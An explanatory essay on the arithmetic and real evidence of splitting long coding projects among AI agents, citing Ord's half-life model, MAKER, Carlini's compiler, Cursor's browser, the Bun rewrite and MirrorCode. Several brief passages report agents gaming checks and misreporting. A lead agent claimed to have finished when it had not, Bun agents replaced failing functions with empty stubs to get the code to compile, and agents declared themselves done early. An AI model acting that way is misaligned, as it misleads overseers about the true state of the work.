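### What engineers who use agents say

Some developers of coding agents have advised against splitting work between multiple agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, imagines two agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent misunderstands its instructions and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the other makes a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both agents the full original instructions helps, but the bird and background may still clash in style because neither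 agent can see what the other is doing.

Yan's explanation was that "actions carry implicit decisions". Copying context between agents therefore has limited benefit, because even agents with identical information and the same model make new decisions as soon as they start work. He recommended using a single agent in one continuous run. For very long tasks, he suggested having another model condense the history, but warned that this was hard to get right. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, September 2025), a summary of a session with Yan, still compared divided work to a game of telephone.

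Opinions changed sooner about research tasks. Willison (2025), a programmer who had been sceptical of systems with several agents, wrote in June that Anthropic's account of its research system had convinced him. The agents in that system search for information, so they don't have to write code that fits together.

By April 2026, Yan had partly changed his mind about coding as well. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that extra agents now help when they contribute advice or checks and only one agent writes the code. This resembles Brooks's team around a chief programmer. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The review agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, partly because models make worse decisions as their context gets longer. The coding agent then uses its wider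 knowledge of the task to decide which reported bugs matter.

This goes against the idea that everyone on a project needs the same deep understanding. An agent new to the work seems to help with reviewing, as long as another agent knows what the user asked for. But Yan is describing his own company's product, and he doesn't compare it with a single agent doing the same large project.

Devin can also act as a manager that divides up perhaps a week's work, gives the pieces to other copies of itself and combines the results. Getting this to work coherently took more effort than Yan expected. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrongly assumed that the copies working for them had the same information they did. He still considers large groups of agents negotiating freely with one another "mostly a distraction". Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination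 patterns* (2026) is similarly cautious and recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work.

The developer Wes McKinney is still more worried about design. In an essay also called *The Mythical Agent-Month*, he says that separate agent sessions can produce contradictory plans, which people then have to reconcile. As his projects approached 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with unnecessary code from earlier sessions. A single agent with a very long horizon might also write too much code, so this isn't clear evidence against splitting. McKinney admits such problems may look quaint in two years, but he doesn't see how even flawless coding agents would make it easier to decide what to build.

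Yan lists several unsolved problems, including how an agent working on one piece can tell the others about a discovery that should change their work. In the shop example, the checkout agent might learn that some customers pay by bank transfer, which takes two days, when the inventory agent has already written code that releases unpaid stock after an hour.

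## When splitting raises the chance of success: the arithmetic

Suppose the online shop would take a skilled engineer 160 hours, a little under a month, and the agent building it has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The agent's chance of success depends on how the risk of failure builds up over a project and on what happens when a piece is wrong. The figures below illustrate what follows from different assumptions. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

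### Splitting without checks

The simplest assumption comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, where the hours are those a human would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. With a half-life of *h* hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

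$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

The agent completes a 16-hour task half the time and a 32-hour task a quarter of the time. The shop takes 160 hours, which is ten half-lives, so the agent builds it with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose an orchestrator divides the shop into 20 eight-hour pieces and gives each to a new agent. Each piece succeeds with probability 2⁻⁰·⁵, or 70.7%. All 20 must succeed, so the chance of completing the shop is 0.707²⁰, which is again 2⁻¹⁰. Under the half-life model, splitting alone doesn't improve the odds, whatever the length of the pieces, because the exponents always add up to −10.

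Ord used this reasoning to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. He thought the model's good fit to METR's data suggested that long tasks are chains of steps that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

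### Checking the pieces and trying again

Splitting becomes useful when something can tell good pieces from bad ones. Suppose a perfect checker examines each piece, and the agent gets up to four independent tries at it. A piece then fails only if all four tries fail, which happens 0.293⁴ of the time, or about 0.7%. The chance of completing the shop is

$$\left(1-(1-0.707)^4\right)^{20}\approx 0.86$$

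With four tries at the undivided shop, the agent would succeed only 0.4% of the time. Splitting also greatly reduces the work lost to failures. With no limit on tries, an eight-hour piece takes 1.41 tries on average, so the agent attempts about 226 hours of work in total. The undivided shop would take 1,024 tries on average, or about 164,000 hours.

Most checkers let some bad work through. Suppose this one accepts all correct pieces but also 10% of wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. On each try, the agent has a 70.7% chance of producing a correct piece, which the checker accepts, and a 2.9% chance of producing a wrong piece that the checker also accepts. Otherwise it tries again. The share of accepted pieces that are correct is therefore

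$$\frac{0.707}{0.707+0.1\times 0.293}\approx 0.960$$

All twenty pieces are correct with probability 0.960²⁰, or about 44%.

The next table repeats these calculations for pieces of different lengths.

| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | One try, no checker | Four tries, perfect checker | Unlimited tries, checker passes 10% of wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
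| 40 hours | 4 | 0.1% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 20 | 0.1% | 86% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 40 | 0.1% | 97% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 160 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 49% |

Shorter pieces keep raising the chance of success if the checker is perfect, but with the leaky checker the chance levels off at 50%. When the pieces are very short, a checker that misses a tenth of the mistakes has the same effect as an agent that makes a tenth as many, which lengthens the half-life from 16 hours to 160. The orchestrator needs a better checker to exceed 50%. One that passed only 1% of wrong work would raise the chance to 92% with eight-hour pieces.

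An agent can also repair a piece that fails a test instead of starting over, because the failure often shows what is wrong. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that write a set of tests and then keep improving their program against it. Later rounds can usually correct a confused decision. For software that is easy to test, a calculation based on four separate tries may therefore understate what an agent can do.

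### Pieces the agent never gets right

Retries work so well in these calculations because each try is independent of the last. Suppose instead that each piece has a one-in-ten chance of being beyond the agent, however often it tries, and that the agent eventually gets all the others right. The shop then succeeds only if none of its twenty pieces is too hard:

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

Even a perfect checker can't raise this 12%, although it can show which pieces are stuck.

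Real agents' failures do seem to cluster in this way. Greenblatt notes that the 50% in a 50% horizon comes mostly from some tasks being harder for the agent than others, and less from random failures on any one task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Some of that agreement is harmless because it is on tasks the agent always completes.

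In METR's results for GPT-5, the agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon. If the shop consisted of ten 16-hour pieces and each had a one-in-three chance of being one the agent always fails, the project would succeed at most (2/3)¹⁰ of the time, or about 2%, even with unlimited retries. Shorter pieces would presumably include fewer that the agent always fails, but METR's curve doesn't show how many fewer.

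Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, but it is hard to say by how much. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model that gives each task its own difficulty. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was around 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about five minutes on tasks picked at random. Kwa replied that METR's method gave 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's estimate of the variation included errors in METR's guesses of how long some tasks take people.

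The 12% also assumes that hard pieces are scattered at random across projects. If they instead made up half of one project in five and none of the other four, they would still be a tenth of all pieces, but the agent could finish 80% of projects. For example, a shop that uses only common technology might have no hard pieces, while one that has to connect to an old warehouse system might have many.

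A customer who doesn't need full automation can also give the hard pieces to a person. A 160-hour project would have two hard pieces on average, which is 16 hours of human work. An agent that could finish only 12% of such shops alone would then do about 90% of the work on a typical one. This is probably optimistic, because the person would first have to understand code they didn't write.

### Faults between the pieces

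So far, the shop works whenever all its pieces do. But the checkout and the inventory panel can both pass their own checks and still disagree about when to reserve stock. Let *r* be the chance that an accepted piece is correct, *n* the number of pieces, and *d* the chance that adding a piece to the earlier work creates a fault that no check on a single piece can detect. Then

$$P=r^{\,n}(1-d)^{\,n-1}$$

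A 2% chance of a fault at each join lowers the shop's chance of success from 86% to about 59%, assuming twenty pieces of eight hours each, 19 joins, a perfect checker and four tries. Shorter pieces no longer always help, because they add joins. Forty four-hour pieces have 39 joins and succeed about 44% of the time, the same as ten 16-hour pieces. Eight hours is close to the best length under these assumptions.

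If every pair of the twenty pieces could conflict, there would be 190 possible conflicts, and a 2% risk of each would reduce the 59% estimate to about 2%. A good division keeps most pairs from depending on each other, as Parnas's information hiding was meant to do. Tests of the complete shop would also catch some of these faults, but an agent would have to work out which piece to change.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

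The half-life model implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09.

Both values come from one fitted curve, so they are weaker evidence against a constant risk than they seem. Kwa warns in his note for METR that the curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If an agent improves on hard tasks, its 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at easy ones.

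Alexander Barry gave an example of the distortion in a March 2026 note for METR. He changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved its results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Barry also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.29, close to the half-life prediction.

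By then Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more general formula:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk per hour falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

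When nobody checks the pieces, *k* determines whether splitting helps. If the risk of failure returns to its first-hour level with each new agent, splitting a project into *n* equal pieces multiplies the exponent by *n*¹⁻ᵏ.

| *k* | Undivided shop, one try | Twenty pieces, one try each | Twenty pieces, perfect checker and four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6% | 0.01% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 86% |
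| 1.5 | about 1 in 3 billion | 0.7% | 96% |

If *k* is 0.6, splitting without checks sharply lowers the chance of success, because each new agent has to get through the risky early hours again. With a good checker, splitting helps in every row, so the disputed value of *k* matters less than how many pieces the agent can't do.

The value of *k* matters more for pieces that nobody can check. An agent with a 16-hour half-life could do a 14-minute piece with 99% reliability if *k* is 1, but the piece would have to take less than a minute if *k* is 0.6. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

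A falling curve also doesn't prove that the risk falls as the agent works through a task. Ord noted in his 2025 paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. Suppose the agent's half-life is 100 hours on half of all projects and 5 hours on the other half, and stays constant during each project. Across both kinds, its 50% horizon is still 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 3.4 hours, roughly a fifth as long, and that ratio is typical of METR's results. The agent builds an undivided 160-hour shop about 16% of the time, nearly always when the shop is one of the easy projects. Splitting the work into twenty pieces, with a perfect checker and four tries at each piece, raises this to about 50%, but nearly all the successes are still on easy projects.

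Zhao proves that METR's curves can't separate these explanations, and instead uses repeated attempts at the same task. If the risk of failure per hour is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed on both of two attempts at a four-hour task as on one attempt at an eight-hour task, even if some tasks are much harder than others. The five most capable models in METR's original data succeeded on both attempts more often than this. This suggests that the risk per hour rises during a task, as it would if errors compound. But when Zhao used only the tasks in METR's enlarged suite that people had completed under timed conditions, the evidence was too weak to rule out a constant risk for any of the ten leading models.

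Zhao accepts that even the stronger result may arise because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. To find out, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, which METR's data don't include. For now, neither a falling nor a rising risk is well established.

### Why longer tasks go wrong

Researchers have suggested several reasons why agents fail more often on longer tasks, and splitting would help with only some of them. The most familiar reason is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Checks and retries are a good remedy for such mistakes, since the next attempt will probably go better.

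The long run itself may also make the agent worse. Companies train models mostly on short tasks, so a run of many hours is unlike most of their training. The context window also fills with the agent's earlier work, including its mistakes, and a model that reads a lot of bad code may continue in the same style. If so, starting each piece with a new agent would help even without a checker, as long as the handover notes don't pass on the mistakes.

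Longer tasks may also require rarer knowledge. Many of METR's longest tasks involve specialised problems in cryptography or machine learning. An agent that lacks the necessary knowledge will fail on every retry, and splitting the task may only isolate the piece that needs it.

Another explanation is that longer tasks tend to be less well defined and to depend more on judgement. An eight-hour coding task already involves some design, and a month-long project usually involves talking to a customer. Splitting the project doesn't remove these decisions, and checkers for them are hard to write. Agents also manage their time badly and often persist with an approach that isn't working. An orchestrator could stop them after a fixed number of hours, but an AI orchestrator may have the same weakness.

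People may be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. If the risk of failure were constant over time, that rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but Ord observed that it was still above 20%. However, the people in the data differed in ability, which could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected a mistake.

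### Experiments on long execution

Agents can fail on long tasks even when they don't have to plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could carry out tasks with many steps when given a correct plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models still failed to complete them. So even a perfect plan from the orchestrator would not be enough for the shop if one agent had to carry it out in a single long run.

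Sinha and colleagues also found that small gains in accuracy on each step can greatly increase the length of task a model completes. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693.

Meyerson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by splitting the work as finely as possible. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

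The system asks a model for one move at a time and gives it only the information needed for that move. It discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly. It then keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other (this *k* is unrelated to the one in Ord's formula). If the correct move has probability *p* on each try and competes with a single wrong move, it wins the vote with probability

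$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.99. A model that gave one answer per move would almost certainly make a mistake within the first thousand moves. With a required lead of three votes, the system would complete all 1,048,575 moves about 34% of the time. With a lead of four, it would succeed about 99% of the time, using roughly four million calls to the model. The real experiment succeeded with a relatively small model, which supports the claim that splitting work into very small steps can sometimes replace a more capable agent.

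Voting has a limit similar to that of retries. It works only if the model is more likely to choose the correct move than any particular wrong one. If the model usually makes the same mistake at some step in the puzzle, more votes will make the system more likely to repeat it.

The puzzle is also much easier to divide than a shop. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that the steps were known in advance, and left open how a system could find a good division by itself. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that this assumption is unrealistic for real work, where somebody has to discover the boundaries between steps. But they also tested their alternative on the Towers of Hanoi, so their experiment doesn't show that a system can find those boundaries in software.

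In the puzzle, each position also contains everything a new agent needs to know about the past, so it doesn't matter why an earlier agent moved a disk. But a new agent working on the shop can read all the code and still not know why refunds restore stock only after a day, or that the owner has already rejected the obvious alternative.

Voting is also harder to apply to software. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if the moves match exactly. Two agents that each write a correct refund function will rarely write the same code, though another model could perhaps judge whether the two versions are equivalent. Agents can also reach different answers that are both reasonable. The checkout agents and the inventory agents could each vote unanimously on when to reserve stock, but their code would still conflict if the two groups chose different times.

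The Towers of Hanoi has no integration faults, so *d* is zero, because the puzzle is solved if every move is correct. Software projects come closest to this when agents rebuild an existing program, because they can compare each piece, and then the whole, with the original.

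## What large agent-built projects show

Most of the large programs that agents built in 2026 were copies or translations of existing software. Splitting them into short tasks should work well, and it often did, but the people in charge had to step in more than you would expect from the headline figures.

### A C compiler with no orchestrator

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see how much Claude Opus 4.6 could build without supervision. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), he describes how sixteen copies of the model wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000.

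His specification was short. He asked for a compiler written from scratch in the Rust programming language. It had to be compatible with GCC, the standard open-source compiler, and able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He made a few design decisions, such as how the compiler would represent a program internally while optimising it, and left the agents to work out the rest.

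No orchestrator divided the work. Each agent usually picked the most obvious next task and wrote a small file to claim it, so that the others would choose something else. It then wrote the code, merged it with the other agents' changes and stopped. The scaffold then started a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent had to work out the state of the project from the code and progress notes. The project took almost 2,000 sessions. The average session lasted under three hours, even assuming that all sixteen agents ran day and night. On average, each session cost about $10 and added about 50 lines to the finished program.

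Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes and added tests to catch them. He thinks the checker has to be nearly perfect, because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. An agent left to itself would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on every change.

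The agents also used the tests to divide the work. While many tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once 99% passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. They got stuck when they moved on to the Linux kernel. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes, so running sixteen agents was no better than running one.

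Carlini found a way to split the kernel too, because a kernel can still run if different compilers handle different files. He wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in that remainder. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files. Even so, some pairs of files worked separately with the new compiler but failed together, and the agents needed a further technique to find those pairs.

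When the first division of the work stopped working, a person divided it again, and he needed a finished compiler to do it. The online shop has no finished version to compare against, so nobody can replace its inventory panel with one known to be correct and see whether the checkout still fails.

The compiler came to about 100,000 lines. It can build a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It also has serious gaps. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took more than 60, so it uses GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several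 of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked, and he concluded that the model was close to its limit.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. He was generally impressed and argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over the implementation, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

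Carlini has given the same project to every model in the Claude 4 series. Opus 4.5, for which METR estimated a time horizon of just over five hours, produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. If skill at short tasks were enough, more sessions should have made up for the weaker model. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Carlini doesn't report giving the models the same scaffold and budget.

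### A browser and its coordination schemes

Wilson Lin works at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. In January 2026 he reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser and written over a million lines of code. A browser's many parts must work together, so Lin could not simply give each agent a failing test to fix.

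Lin began with a single agent, which he repeatedly told to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of what it was doing and announced success long before it had finished. He then had an agent work out how the major pieces depended on each other, and manually started other agents on those pieces. They produced more code, but the results were not much better because the agents couldn't communicate. *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account of the same project, describes what he tried next.

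| Scheme | What happened |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in a shared file and lock it while they write | Agents forgot to release the lock, and twenty of them did the work of one to three |
| Equal agents share the file without locks | Agents made small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems |
| A planner writes the plan, a lead agent runs the workers, and a judge decides whether to continue | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems |
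| One lead agent plans and supervises continuously | The lead stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed to have finished |
| A top planner gives parts of the project to sub-planners, and workers do single tasks | Lin kept this scheme |

In the last scheme, planners write no code and workers know nothing about the wider project. A worker finishes its task on its own copy of the code, then reports to the planner that requested the work, including any concerns, discoveries and departures from the plan. This partly answers Yan's question about how one agent's discovery reaches the others. If the checkout agent learned that bank transfers take two days, it would report this to a planner, which could create a new task for the inventory panel if it noticed that the delay mattered there.

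Lin also removed two controls. One was an integrator agent that approved and merged all the work but became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that the code must be free of errors after every change. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system, because many agents would rush to fix it and get in one another's way. Without the rule, the agents committed up to about 1,000 changes an hour, and Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady.

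People revised the instructions and the scaffold many times before the week-long run, but nobody intervened once it had started. In *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, Cursor says it built the scaffold to address predictable failures by leading models on long tasks. The posts give no dollar cost, though the first mentions trillions of tokens.

People disagreed about whether the browser worked. Cursor had asked whether agents could keep such a project going for days, and Fortune (2026) reported that the answer was "mostly yes". But neither of Lin's posts gives a score on a standard browser test. In the second, he conceded that the agents had used some existing libraries although they were supposed to build the browser from scratch, that the code was "almost entirely runnable", and that he had never intended anybody outside the company to use it. Because Lin deliberately allowed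 some errors, a sceptic could have downloaded the code while it was broken, and Lin could have replied that other agents would soon repair it.

Lin admits that an early version of the browser, which couldn't run the scripts in web pages, had an architecture unsuited to growing into a full browser. He blamed his specification. The shop's owner would discover the same kind of mistake when asking for gift cards. In a later run, agents did recover from such a mistake. They split the single large program into many self-contained parts, which left the code badly broken, and got it working again within a few days. Agents can apparently restructure a large program quickly, but it is less clear that they would know when this is necessary. Lin doesn't say whether an agent or a person chose the new structure.

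### Translating Bun

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Its developers had written 535,496 lines in the language Zig and kept finding memory faults of a kind that Rust often catches before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how agents translated all of this code in eleven days in May. Sumner has a stake in the result, since Anthropic owns Bun and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, but his account is unusually detailed.

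Before any agent wrote Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the old code. The discussion became a porting guide. Agents then examined every data structure to work out how long its contents had to stay in memory, and recorded their answers in a table for later agents. Sumner read through both documents, then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

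He organised the work into about fifty workflows, each of which repeated the same steps for every item on a list. One agent wrote the code, two reviewed it for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the busiest times, about 64 agents worked at once.

The first attempt went wrong within two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code began undoing one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he later told agents to get each part to compile, some replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty ones. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. He watched the workflows for most of the eleven days, and when something failed, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by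 hand.

None of the translated code worked at first, but the errors became the next list of tasks. Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 parts that could compile separately, but many of them depended on each other in circles. His preparations had missed this, so he ran one workflow to decide where the affected code should go and another to move it. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, according to Sumner, although The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600. Agents worked through the errors part by part.

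The last list came from Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner accepted the new code when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, or about 6,000 hours in total. That makes the cost around $27 per hour of human work replaced, not counting Sumner's own time.

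He later found 19 regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a check in the old program also added a file to a list. Rust leaves such checks out of the version it builds for users, so the file was added only in the developers' version. About 4% of the new code is in blocks where Rust's memory protections don't fully apply, but the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

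Of the large projects, Bun has the best evidence of practical success, but it is also the least like the shop. Sumner asked the agents to preserve the existing architecture, so his team had already made nearly all the design decisions over the previous five years. He was also there throughout to notice when an agent misunderstood the program. Naur's group B got into difficulty when working on its own because it had no such person.

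### MirrorCode

Carlini, Lin and Sumner each describe one project that they worked hard to make succeed, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often agents fail. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests several models on the same kind of task across 25 programs, from small command-line tools to interpreters for programming languages.

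The agent must write a new program that produces exactly the same output as an existing one. It can run the original but can't read its source code, and it gets the documentation and some example tests but no internet access. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. Epoch AI also runs the new program on a separate system without the original, so that the new program can't pass by calling it. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

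In MirrorCode, unlike in the other projects, one agent both divides up the work and does all of it. It runs in a simple scaffold that condenses its history when the context window fills up. The agent can't see the source code, so it has to devise a structure for the whole program, but it can run the visible tests as often as it likes. Its success is therefore evidence about how long one agent can keep a project going, though working from a condensed history is partly like relying on handover notes.

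In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or very roughly 80 to 650 hours. A month-long project falls well inside that range. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one that involved an unusual command for editing dates. They did not solve the task under the benchmark's rule, although Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

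The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, at the launch, all the models tested could reliably rebuild the small programs but none could rebuild any in the largest group. Overall success rates were 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 32% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Agents that failed typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

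A bigger budget might be enough for some of these programs. In April results reproduced in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), Opus 4.6 was still making progress on Pkl, a programming language, when it reached its token limit. Epoch AI thought it would plausibly finish with more tokens. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days per attempt, so it would cut off anything like the 19-day run. It covers 15 medium and large programs, most of which agents must build in two languages, one common and one rarely used, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from June. In September, Epoch AI still described the benchmark as not fully solved.

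The agents may also have benefited from remembering the original programs, which are all open source, so the models probably saw the code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, which suggests that memory didn't dominate the results but doesn't rule out some effect. Even a vague memory could matter, because a model that recalls how the original program was organised starts with a tested way to divide it.

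MirrorCode's tasks are also less representative of ordinary software work than METR's main suite, because the agent is given a working program and has to reproduce its behaviour exactly. A customer who already had a working copy of the shop would seldom need someone to build an identical one.

### Products that grow by request

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that is closer to how software is built in practice. Replit, whose platform lets people build software by asking an agent for one feature after another, tests models on 17 web products modelled on widely used software. Each product grows over about 14 requests. Another agent then operates the finished product in a web browser and works through about 32 test plans. The build passes only if every plan passes.

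The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of their builds. The gap may be this large because a fully working product has to pass every plan. If each of 32 plans had an independent 98% chance of passing, all of them would pass only 52% of the time. The actual figure is somewhat higher, so the failures may be concentrated in certain builds. On the products that Catasta has made public, the success rate rose quickly, from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family, while the cost of a build fell by more than half.

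These results weaken the claim that agents succeed only when they can copy a running program exactly. But Replit uses the benchmark to choose models for its own platform, and the benchmark tests products from a user's perspective, which leaves out code quality. Somebody has also already divided each product into feature requests before the agents start.

### Greenblatt's trials

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research ran his own tests in early 2026, using an orchestrator he had written. Two of them were software projects that he thought would take between 3 and 30 person-years. He estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, the agents' program equalled or nearly equalled a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. He expected the other program to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program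 of its kind. By his figures, the agents did between 1% and a third of the work, so the tests are evidence of months of progress rather than completed projects.

Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance on what to pursue, which measures to use and what infrastructure to build on, and he has since reused much of it. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities, tell them to continue when they considered themselves finished, and ask them to clean up their code. The code was poor, though he believes methods he developed later would have made it mostly acceptable. He thinks a person could improve such projects a lot by giving 15 minutes of advice every day or so, because agents often make mistakes that are obvious even to someone who barely knows the project.

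He hasn't said what the two projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates. He tried several prompts and scaffold settings and found they made surprisingly little difference.

His agents did much worse on a research task, improving an AI system that people had already optimised well. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on it. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

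### Why easily checked work goes so far

Greenblatt used these trials, the C compiler and some other results to estimate in March that agents had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that this was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, and thought a factor of more than 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of four. He thought the horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

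MirrorCode's June results are hard to reconcile with the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate. Its tasks are about as easy to check as software can be, and Epoch AI thinks the hardest would take a person months. No model solved any of the largest tasks. The strict pass mark may explain part of the difference, since Greenblatt counts useful but imperfect work. Better scaffolds might also have helped, as he expected for this kind of task.

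Greenblatt explains the gap mainly by the properties of the tasks. When tests take little effort to run, agents can test and repair their work many times. A program with many separate features is easier to improve in small steps, while one that runs many processes at once or is built around a difficult algorithm may need careful design from the start. He also considers whether METR used weak scaffolds, but thinks this explains only a minor part of the gap.

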